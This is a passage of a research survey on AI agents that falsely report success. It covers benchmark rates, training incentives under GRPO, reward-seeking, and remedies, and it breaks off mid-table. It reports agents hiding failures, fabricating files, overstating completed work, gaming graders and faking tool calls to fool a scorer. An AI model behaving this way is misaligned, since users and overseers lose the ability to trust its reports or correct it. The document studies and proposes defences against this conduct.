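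For OverclaimBench, smaller and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers used larger ones, with nested folders and defects spread over several files. Real code often looks like this, but because they selected for the behaviour, the 80.4% is not an estimate for agents' work in general. The benchmark also has only five tasks, and repeating them does not add variety. Because the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, the results may be biased against that model or its developer.

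### Tasks that nobody could complete

An agent that has read half the files can still go back and read the rest. When a task is impossible, the agent has to admit failure or hide it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle built in, in fields such as medicine, law and economics. They define the behaviour they were looking for as

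Φ(R_f, g) > Φ(τ, g)

g is the goal, R_f is the agent's final report, and τ is its trajectory. The function Φ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds only when the report describes a success and the trajectory shows a failure.

| Obstacle | What counted as hiding it | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file are broken | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5%, 97.5% |
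| The file lacks the information needed | Answering without mentioning the gap | 76.4% | 55%, 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one lies beside it | Answering from the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5%, 90% |
| The agent has no download tool | Not reporting that the download failed | 72.0% | 30%, 97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting that the download failed | 60.7% | 0%, 82.5% |

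Some agents also fabricated evidence. In 22.3% of the tasks without a download tool and 45.0% of those with a nonexistent file, the agent wrote a file itself and passed it off as the requested download. Guo and colleagues did not count a file as fabricated if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them, so its fabrication rate for nonexistent files was zero. However, it failed to report the missing download tool in 72.5% of tasks.

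These fake files can fool any principal that accepts a file as proof of a download, because they have the right names and contain plausible text. To detect a fake, a verifier would have to compare it with the original or check the trajectory to see where it came from.

Part of the concealment came from the instructions. Many tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, which left the agent little room to report a problem. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models that had hidden failures especially often, and the rate of hidden failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. In a separate test, they told the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual, and the rate fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. A principal can therefore prevent many false reports with a better prompt, but far from all.

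The 11 models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are older than those in OverclaimBench. Because every task was impossible, the experiment does not measure how often agents meet such obstacles in ordinary use.

### Failures that agents report as successes

Advani examined failed runs of ordinary benchmark tasks. The larger of his two collections has 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by eight model families, on tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program compared each run's final database with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed.

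Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" marked a message as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" marked it as an honest admission. This gave 616 false successes (35.6% of the failures), 753 honest failures (43.5%) and 361 ambiguous cases. In a sample of 200 from the first two groups, human labels agreed with the phrase search 91.5% of the time.

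The method can still misclassify individual messages. If an agent issues a refund but leaves another part of the request undone, it has failed the task, but its statement about the refund is true. A phrase search can't distinguish that statement from a false claim that a refund was issued.

The share of failures that models reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

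The rates also differed between the three businesses, at 45% for the airline, 47% for the shop and 3% for the telecom company. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a repair worked. Agents plausibly make fewer false claims when the customer can check, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only the telecom company works this way, and it differs from the other two businesses in other ways too.

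His second collection doesn't require interpreting messages. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field when it finishes. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

This figure covers only part of the benchmark. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, because that entry carries no information, and 3,120 runs that stopped without writing anything. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are also old. In the false successes, agents often looked things up repeatedly, changed nothing and then declared the task complete. Failed runs on the easiest tasks ended in a false "success" 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% on the hardest, so difficulty alone does not explain the behaviour.

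Because false successes have typical wording and sequences of actions, even a simple program can find many of them. Advani trained one on word frequencies in τ²-bench runs. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, far more than the LLM judges he tried, though half of its flags were false alarms. The program relies on the style of a report and doesn't check the database. When Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident tone, the program's verdict changed in roughly 20–25% of cases, so agents trained against such a detector might learn to evade it.

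### Reports to real developers

Benchmarks have known answers, but their tasks and users are artificial. SWE-chat is a public collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who agreed to share their logs. Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 of its sessions and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports on actual work. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went identifiably beyond them, so a claim was not unfaithful just because the agent had not tested it.

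By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used a different sample of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted the claims into four categories, and a few claims fell into more than one.

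Overstated success made up 69.3%. In one case, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the change never reached the developer's request. The tests were real, so a verifier that checked only them would have accepted the claim.

Misreported observations made up 13.3%. One agent added four tasks to a list of open tasks and said the list had grown from 6 to 14, rather than to 10. Faulty technical explanations, such as guessing the cause of a bug and stating it as fact, made up 12.4%. The remaining category, at 8.3%, was real evidence applied to the wrong thing. For example, one agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version.

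Correcting the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. These times exclude the gaps between an agent's output and the user's next message, so they leave out most of the time the developer spent reading and testing. An automatic classifier, whose labels the researchers reviewed, marked 40.28% of user messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions.

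Nobody knows how many false reports in SWE-chat went unchallenged. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, counted only problems that a developer had visibly objected to. They used a language model to extract cases from 20,574 sessions in SWE-chat and a second collection, and then to discard those without evidence in the conversation. Of the 16,118 episodes that remained, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, or about 18 such episodes per 100 sessions. This is well below the 37% of reports that Yang and colleagues found unfaithful, as one would expect if developers overlook some false reports or don't bother to complain. However, the two studies used different samples and definitions, so the gap doesn't measure how many false reports developers miss.

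Tang and colleagues also found that problems of all kinds became rarer per message between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. This increase in share was statistically significant overall, but not within code-editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Part of the trend may be due to command-line sessions, which have more of this problem and became more common over the period.

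Both studies describe early adopters who made their logs public. Claude models wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues analysed, so the 37% figure is weak evidence about other developers' models.

### Comparing each claim with the log

Yang and colleagues used their four categories to build FaithDetector, a checking procedure that runs on the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the trajectory up to that point, but nothing that happened later, such as a complaint. It compares each checkable claim with the records, looking for misread results, evidence from the wrong source or version, overly broad completion claims, and unsupported explanations. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the passages it relied on, and its reasons.

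The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it failed to flag | 13.0% | 40.3% |
| Faithful claims it flagged wrongly | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Share of its flags that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |
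| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 97.2% on faithful claims and 88.9% on unfaithful ones, so its macro-F1 is somewhat higher than its score on unfaithful claims, which are the ones a principal worries about.

One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, which the simple question had failed to reveal. In another case FaithDetector was too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards, even though that command normally creates it.

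For a principal, 13% is a low false acceptance rate, but it applies to single claims in reports by agents that had no reason to evade this detector. The method also needs an intact trajectory and, like any check of record evidence, can't confirm the final state.

### Accurate reports on poor work

An agent's report can fully match its own records even when the work is bad. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents create new agents, extend existing ones or improve their scores. The coding agent could test its work on a few visible cases. The researchers then ran the delivered agent on hidden cases that covered more of the requirements.

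The 50 attempts to create an agent scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. The researchers checked 42 final reports from these attempts against the coding agent's trajectory, its files and the feedback it had received. Despite the low scores, only 6 of the reports claimed a completion that these records contradicted. For attempts to improve an agent, 3 of 19 reports did.

The difference comes largely from what the coding agents could see. Eleven of the creation attempts scored at least 90 points on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. An agent that truthfully reports its visible score hasn't contradicted its records, but a customer who relies on the report will be disappointed. If Wang and colleagues had compared the reports with the hidden results, they would probably have counted many more as false.

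All nine reports that the records contradicted had claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. The numbers are small, but they fit Townsend's argument that audits should concentrate on reports that bring the agent some benefit.

In 13 of the 33 runs in which a coding agent delivered an extension to an existing agent, the extended agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One of these, a documentation agent, left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every hidden case but still reported that its work was complete. AI agents did the initial labelling for this analysis, and the researchers reviewed the labels and counts.

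### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The main figures look as if they measured one quantity, but each is a share of something different.

| Source | What counted as false | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Claiming a complete review, or hiding that it was incomplete | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Hiding an obstacle | Impossible tasks, by type | 54–76% |
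| Advani, τ²-bench | Claiming success in the closing message | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Entering "success" in the database | 1,879 failed runs with an entry | 75.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | A misreport that a developer objected to | 16,118 visible problems | 22.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | A completion claim that the agent's records contradict | 61 final reports | 14.8% |

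As shares of all runs, the 80.4% becomes 54.6%, and the 35.6% for τ²-bench becomes 6.2%. The figures for the impossible tasks can't be converted this way, because the researchers designed those tasks so that every run would fail.

The share of failures that agents report as successes can also rise as agents improve. Suppose one agent fails 50 of 100 tasks and reports 20 of those failures as successes, while a better agent fails 10 and reports 6 as successes. The share rises from 40% to 60%, even though the number of false claims falls from 20 to 6.

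Longer reports are more likely to contain a mistake because they make more claims, whereas a one-word "done" makes only one. The reports used to test FaithDetector averaged almost six checkable claims each, and a report counted toward the 37% if even one of them was unfaithful.

*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, also compares neutral instructions with instructions that push the agent to report success. Deception was more frequent under pressure in all three of its tasks. An average across studies would therefore depend on how many of them applied pressure.

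A principal deciding whether to check an agent's work also needs to know what share of completion claims are false. Two of the studies allow a rough estimate. In OverclaimBench, 409 runs falsely claimed a complete review, and only 366 touched every file. Even if all 366 claimed a complete review, more than half of such claims were false. In τ²-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded and 616 failed runs claimed success. If every successful run also claimed success, about 7% of the claims were false, or about 11% if the ambiguous messages count as false claims.

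With the 21% threshold from the running example, checking would be worthwhile for the file reviews but not for the customer-service tasks. This holds only as long as agents and their operators don't adapt to the lack of checks.

### What the rates say about intent

None of these measures shows that an agent meant to mislead anyone. OverclaimBench defines an overclaim without reference to intent, and Advani compares only a claim with an outcome. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour deception but state that they do not mean a maliciously learned policy, and their inequality would also hold for an agent that had lost track of what it had done.

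Several of the cases have more ordinary explanations. An agent may trust a subagent's summary, take a successful edit as proof that the program works, or follow an answer format with no place for a warning. Any of these can lead to a false report without the agent aiming to deceive. The training explanations don't require that aim either.

Simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation for some false reports. In one of the impossible tasks, an agent looked for the dose of a blood thinner, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. The agent had the failed search in its context, so it had the information it needed to report honestly, but this doesn't show why it gave a number instead.

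Experiments that vary the incentive address the question more directly. In a case from *DecepEval*, an agent correctly identified a defect in some code but overstated how much work it had completed. Under its instructions, honestly reporting that the code was unchanged would bring an immediate penalty. This pressure evidently affected the agent's report, not its understanding of the problem. But the agent had also been urged to report progress, so it may have been trying to avoid the penalty or simply following instructions.

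## Why might training reward the claim rather than the work?

During training, a developer can accidentally create pressure to report success, even if no prompt does. The verifier that assigns rewards makes mistakes, and when it wrongly rewards a behaviour, that behaviour becomes more likely. The agents in OverclaimBench had neutral instructions and tasks they could have finished, so training is the obvious place to look for a cause.

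### How one accepted false claim changes a model

The arithmetic of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) shows how this can happen. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training a second model, which an earlier method uses to help judge whether an attempt did better than expected. An attempt's score relative to its group is called its advantage, written A_i. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

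Suppose a model tries a coding task eight times and the task is beyond it. Seven attempts score 0, either because they admit failure or because the verifier rejects their claims. The eighth falsely reports that all the tests pass, and the verifier accepts it and gives it a score of 1. The group's mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.331, so the advantages are

false claim: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

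each other attempt: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

If a false claim of success scores higher than honest admissions of failure, the training update makes the false claim more likely and the admissions less likely. In *DeepSeekMath*, every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, the value that determines whether the update makes that token more or less likely. The update therefore also reinforces any sloppy steps that came before the false claim.

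If the verifier had rejected the eighth claim too, all eight attempts would have scored 0. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a group with identical scores produces no update. So with these scores, the model learns from a task it can't do only when the verifier accepts a false claim, and it then learns to make false claims.

Bay and Yearick also prove that, when each score is either 0 or 1, the update's strength is proportional to the group's standard deviation. The table applies their formula to eight attempts at an impossible task.

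| False claims accepted | Advantage of each accepted claim | Advantage of each other attempt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the verifier wrongly passes one of the eight attempts, the update is about two-thirds as strong as it would be if four passed. If seven false claims pass, the one attempt that still admits failure gets an advantage of −2.65. If all eight attempts make false claims that pass, the updates stop, and this task's scores do nothing to push the model back towards honesty.

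Rewarding false claims also makes the model produce more of them, which gives training more chances to reward them. If the verifier accepts a quarter of false claims, the share of eight-attempt groups containing an accepted false claim rises from about 18% when the model makes false claims in a tenth of its attempts to about 66% when it makes them in half.

Changing the formula helps only a little. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.875 and −0.125, and training still reinforces the false claim. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every attempt has the same score. On impossible tasks, this removes the groups in which the verifier made no mistakes and keeps those in which it accepted some false claims.

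### Careless graders or easy tasks

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests two ways training could have produced the overclaims it measured. One is specification gaming, as in the example above. The grader (a verifier that assigns training rewards) can't distinguish a good report from good work, so it rewards convincing reports. A report that admits a gap may even score lower than one that claims the task is complete.

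The other explanation, goal misgeneralisation, can happen even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose a developer trains a model only on short file reviews, where reading everything takes three steps. The model always reads the files and then reports that it has read them. The goals "review the files" and "end with a report that the review is complete" earn the same reward, so training doesn't separate them. If the model has learned the second goal, its behaviour will reveal this only when somebody gives it a long review.

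A developer could tell the two explanations apart by searching its training records for false claims that earned a reward, which specification gaming requires and goal misgeneralisation does not. The developer could also retrain the model on the same tasks with a grader that checks which files the agent opened. This should reduce overclaiming if the old grader had rewarded false claims, but would make little difference if the agent had never made any on those tasks. In that case, the developer would need to add longer tasks and grade them accurately.

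*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* does not run this test, but it cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated in METR's hardest tasks. That fits both explanations, because hard tasks take more effort to complete, while a false claim still takes little. Both explanations could also be true, each of a different part of one model's training.

### Evidence that graders reward false claims

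OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) comes closest to a developer's own account of why this happens. It acknowledges that the o3 model sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks it hadn't. It says models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, to cheat or to trick fallible graders, since attempts that succeed earn a high reward. It also mentions deceptive text in the data from which models first learn language as another possible source. The card supports specification gaming as an explanation, but it gives no count of false claims that graders accepted, so it doesn't show how much of o3's behaviour came from gaming.

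The problem predates coding agents. Developers first used reinforcement learning on chatbots with people as the graders, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* cites several studies of the problem in that setting. Lang and colleagues (2024) showed that when human raters see only part of what a system did, training can inflate their impression of its success. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that an assertive tone made answers seem more factual to raters without making them more factual. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human ratings could make models better at convincing raters without an equal gain in correctness. The raters in these studies mostly read answers, while an agent's grader may also have logs and files to inspect, so error rates may differ.

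Agents may also tamper with those logs if they expect a grader to read them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* reports METR's findings on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories. This happened during an evaluation, so we can't infer from it what their training had rewarded.

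### Models that follow the grader

A model can learn a habit of false reporting without representing the grader at all. But it might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

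Reward-seeking can't be measured just by watching a model, because if the grader rewards honest reports, a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer's wishes will both write them. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote artificial documents about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants, then trained copies of a model on them. They taught one copy that the grader rewards completing the task while the leadership prefers honesty, and taught another the reverse. The more the two copies differ in favour of what each was taught the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

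The researchers could have put the same information in a prompt, but some of the invented preferences were implausible and the model might not have believed them. It might also have recognised the prompt as a test. In one example, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that the graders of the test would reward that choice.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task.

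| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference matters more than the rates. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break far fewer promises than before, perhaps because reading so much about honesty had an effect of its own. The model's average tendency to side with the grader across 14 coding evaluations also rose during training, though more in some than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

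Højmark and colleagues therefore have good evidence that this training run made the model more sensitive to graders. They don't show that the graders were accepting false claims, since a model also earns reward by following an accurate grader. The released o3 had further training, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how often users would have seen such behaviour.

A reward-seeking model's honesty depends on the grader it expects. It has a reason to report accurately if it expects the grader to check its trajectory, but if it expects the grader to read only the summary, it just has a reason to write a good summary. Some o3 checkpoints acted on what they expected a grader to reward. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but other data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward an even one, and the model disregarded the user's request.

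### Apparent success in ordinary use

Ryan Greenblatt describes the same problem from the user's side in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay. He calls the problem "apparent-success-seeking" and bases his account mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had converted the program, it said no.

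He also had agents review each other's work. Reviewers sometimes accepted poor excuses for unfinished work, such as nonexistent time limits, and some write-ups convinced them that an agent had achieved much more than it had. If developers use similar models as graders, such write-ups could earn rewards in training too.

Greenblatt expects the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. He doubts that the models have coherent goals of their own or sabotage work on purpose, and instead suspects a collection of habits that did well in training, such as skipping the parts of a task where a failure would be obvious. He cannot see how Anthropic trained the models, though, and some of his examples may be plain mistakes. He also gives agents unusually long and difficult tasks, so his experience is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet these problems. He thought it about 70%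 likely that, within a year, the behaviour would be greatly reduced or no longer be one of the main obstacles to using agents for work like his.

### Learning to cheat more widely

Careless grading may cause more than false reports. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned reward hacking in the kind of coding environments developers use for real training. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity*, they found that this behaviour generalised to broad misalignment, meaning harmful or dishonest behaviour on unrelated tasks. Standard safety training then removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but not in tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer that checks only its model's conversations could therefore wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

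Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning one way of cheating had apparently made the model respond more to graders in general.

One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which the developer's training prompt permits the exploit, so the model isn't disobeying when it uses the exploit. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that this partly prevents the spread to other tasks but can still have unwanted effects. It also doesn't make the grader more accurate.

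### Paying for an admission of failure

A developer can give an agent a score for admitting that it didn't finish the task. Suppose accepted claims score 1, rejected claims score 0, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability f. A false claim then scores f on average, so an admission must score more than f to be the better choice. If the verifier accepts a quarter of false claims, an admission must score more than 0.25.

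In another group of eight attempts at an impossible task, four make false claims, one of which passes, and the other four admit failure. If admissions score 0, each admission has an advantage of −0.38, while the false claims average +0.38. If admissions score 0.25, both averages are zero. If they score 0.4, each admission has an advantage of +0.24 and the false claims average −0.24. The false claim that passed still has an advantage of +2.14, but the three that failed bring the average below zero.

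Penalizing rejected claims can have the same effect. The size of the penalty matters under GRPO because admissions add a third possible score. If an accepted claim scores 1, an admission 0 and a rejected claim −L, a false claim earns f − (1 − f)L on average, where f is the chance that it is accepted. When f is 0.25, an admission scores higher than the average false claim if L is above a third.

Rewards for admissions can encourage an agent to give up too early. Many tasks are difficult but possible, and real attempts have costs. Suppose the developer deducts 0.1 for the length of a proper attempt, the verifier accepts 95% of good work, and an agent that tries and fails can still admit it. If s is the chance that a proper attempt succeeds and a is the score for an admission, trying pays only when

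s(0.95 − a) > 0.1

| Score for an admission | Best option on an impossible task | Chance of success above which trying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | False claim | 14% |
| 0.3 | Admission | 15% |
| 0.5 | Admission | 22% |
| 0.7 | Admission | 40% |
| 0.8 | Admission | 67% |

The threshold in the first row compares a real attempt with a false claim, because an agent that fails there would make a false claim. An admission score of 0.3 deters false claims and hardly changes how often trying is worthwhile. If fakes improve until 60% pass, admissions must score more than 0.6 to deter them, and an agent would then give up on any task with less than about a 29% chance of success.

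### Training on tasks that cannot be done

Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by building tasks they know are impossible. If an agent admits it couldn't do one of these tasks, the admission must be true, so the developer can give it full marks without checking. The developer can still give no marks for giving up on tasks that can be done.

OpenAI used this method to train gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, as it had for its coding agent Codex. It removed network access from coding tasks or made them too large to finish, disabled web browsers and other tools, and deleted images that users' questions referred to. It rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete these tasks. OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3.

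| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench: share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests resemble the situations OpenAI had trained for. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of unanswerable and badly posed questions. In conversations representative of real use, an automatic monitor that read the models' written reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. The lower rate suggests an improvement outside the tests, although the monitor made errors and the figures cover many kinds of deception.

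The GPT-5.6 models came out eleven months later. In OverclaimBench, they falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and 93.6% of those runs were misleading if failing to mention the gaps also counts. The same rates for the other nine models combined, calculated from the benchmark's counts, were 54.6% and 75.1%. The GPT-5.6 models made explicit false claims slightly less often than the others, but failed to mention gaps more than twice as often.

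OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports mixed results for the same family. OpenAI replaced the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models. It estimated that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but did not correct for the number of behaviours it had compared. In coding work inside OpenAI, however, a monitor found Sol updating a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only inserted the expected answer.

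These results are compatible because OpenAI's remedy and OverclaimBench deal with different failures. A model can recognise and report a missing tool. In a file review, nothing blocks the agent, and it has to admit that it stopped early. Rewards for admissions on infeasible tasks don't cover that case. If only a fifth of the tasks an agent fails are infeasible, and it can't tell which, then a reward of 1 for admitting failure only on infeasible tasks averages 0.2 per admission. A false claim that passes a quarter of the time, and earns 1 when it does, averages 0.25.

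Højmark and colleagues suggest another reason a remedy might not carry over. Training may change only what a model believes graders reward in particular settings, not its tendency to follow the grader. The GPT-5.6 results fit this idea but don't test it. OpenAI may also have trained these models differently from gpt-5-thinking, so the comparison can't show how well the original remedy lasted.

### Scoring the report apart from the work

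An alternative is to use two scores. One grader inspects the result without reading the agent's report, while another compares the report with the trajectory and adds a bonus if the report is accurate. An agent gets the same bonus for admitting failure as for accurately reporting success, so the bonus doesn't encourage giving up. With the numbers above, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 11%, however large the bonus is.

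Sometimes the first grader has to rely on the report, for example because the result is in a merchant's system. A false claim might then earn an average of 0.25 for the work, and the bonus has to make up for that. If the second grader missed 13% of false reports, as FaithDetector did with false claims, the bonus would need to exceed about 0.29. It would probably need to be higher once training had taught agents to get past that grader.

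The second grader must also penalise omissions, since a bonus for accuracy alone could teach an agent to leave out its failures.

Ordinary GRPO gives the whole attempt one advantage. If the scores for the work and the report are added together, an attempt with excellent work and a false report could still score above its group's average, and training would reinforce the report along with the work. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step, where a step's advantage is the sum of its own normalised score and those of all later steps. Since the report comes last, only its own score would determine whether training reinforces it.

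In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a related remedy, which is to reward confessions separately. After the agent has finished, the developer asks for a second report on what it did and rewards that report only for honesty. The confession must not lower the reward for the original task, or the agent would have a reason to hide its failures in the confession too. Confessions therefore give the principal a way to find out about false claims, but those claims can still earn reward in the first report, so the agent has an incentive to make them until the developer improves the first grader.

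Greenblatt's experience suggests why the separation could matter. When he asked an agent afterwards whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. He also tried a program that let the agent stop only after it had written a set statement that the task was thoroughly complete, but agents sometimes wrote the statement when it was false.

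## Can an agent be trained to choose and submit its own proof?

An agent can easily write that it finished a task whether or not it did, so a developer might instead ask for evidence the agent can't write itself. In *SmartSnap*, a team at Tencent's Youtu Lab trained agents to operate phone apps and then select the moments in their own trajectories that prove the task is done. The verifier sees only those moments and a short closing message.

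The researchers wanted to avoid writing a checking script for each task or paying for an LLM judge to read whole trajectories. They argue that such a judge also makes mistakes because much of what it reads is irrelevant. The agent already has its history in context and can still act inside the sandbox.

### How the agent builds its evidence

The agent taps, types and swipes, and after each action the software returns a text description of the screen. Each action and the description that follows it form a numbered pair, written (a_t, s_{t+1}). When the agent judges that it has finished, it reviews its pairs and may take a few more actions only to get better proof. It then calls a "submit" tool once, with its message and the numbers of the one to three pairs it has chosen as proof.

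A program copies those pairs out of the trajectory and passes them to the verifier. The agent therefore chooses its evidence but cannot rewrite it unless it can alter the log itself. Each pair also links a result to an action, so it can help show that the agent made the change rather than finding it already made.

The agent's instructions contain three principles for choosing evidence:

- **Completeness:** include every decisive step, so that the verifier doesn't reject work that the agent did properly.
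- **Conciseness:** leave out everything else, because irrelevant detail makes a language model more likely to accept a failed attempt.
- **Creativity:** if the history contains no good proof, take further actions to create some.

The third principle is the most unusual: the agent can take further steps to find evidence that the task is done. For example, when an agent installing a browser extension clicks "Add extension", the dialog closes, but that doesn't show that the installation worked. The agent can then look for the extension's icon in the toolbar and submit that instead. On the subscription task, it could open the account page after cancelling the video plan and submit the page that lists both plans.

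### What the verifier rewards

The verifier in *SmartSnap* is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reads text but not images. It first decides whether the evidence is relevant to the task. Evidence of failure also counts as relevant. For example, if the task was to turn off Wi-Fi, a settings page with Wi-Fi still on allows a confident verdict. If the agent claims success, the verifier then compares the evidence with every requirement and must cite a particular piece of evidence for each factual statement in its reasoning. It must assume that anything the evidence does not show did not happen. If two screens conflict, it relies on the later one.

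The agent's reward increases by 0.2 for relevant evidence and by another 0.8 for success. DeepSeek-R1 judges each submission three times, and at least two verdicts must be passes. Badly formatted output reduces the reward by 1. Each piece of evidence also carries a small penalty, partly because an agent might otherwise overwhelm the judge with material.

The 0.2 lets a model learn something from tasks that it never completes, since attempts that reach the right page score higher than attempts that don't. But the scheme gives an agent no reason to admit failure. The agent is instructed never to give up or call a task impossible, and the verifier must return a failure verdict whenever the agent admits failure. An admission therefore scores at most 0.2. A false claim of success with the same relevant evidence scores 0.2 + 0.8f on average, where f is the false acceptance rate, so it scores higher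 than an admission whenever f is above zero. If f is 25%, as in the running example, the false claim averages 0.4. This matters less if every task can be done, as the instructions imply, but people may give the same model impossible tasks once they start using it.

### How much did the training help?

The researchers trained their agents on 726 tasks and tested them on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 tasks in nine Android apps. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate recorded attempts by two larger models, which had submitted evidence in the same way. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using the reward above. The table shows the share of test tasks completed.

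| Model | Prompting only | Fine-tuning without evidence | Fine-tuning with evidence | Reinforcement learning added |
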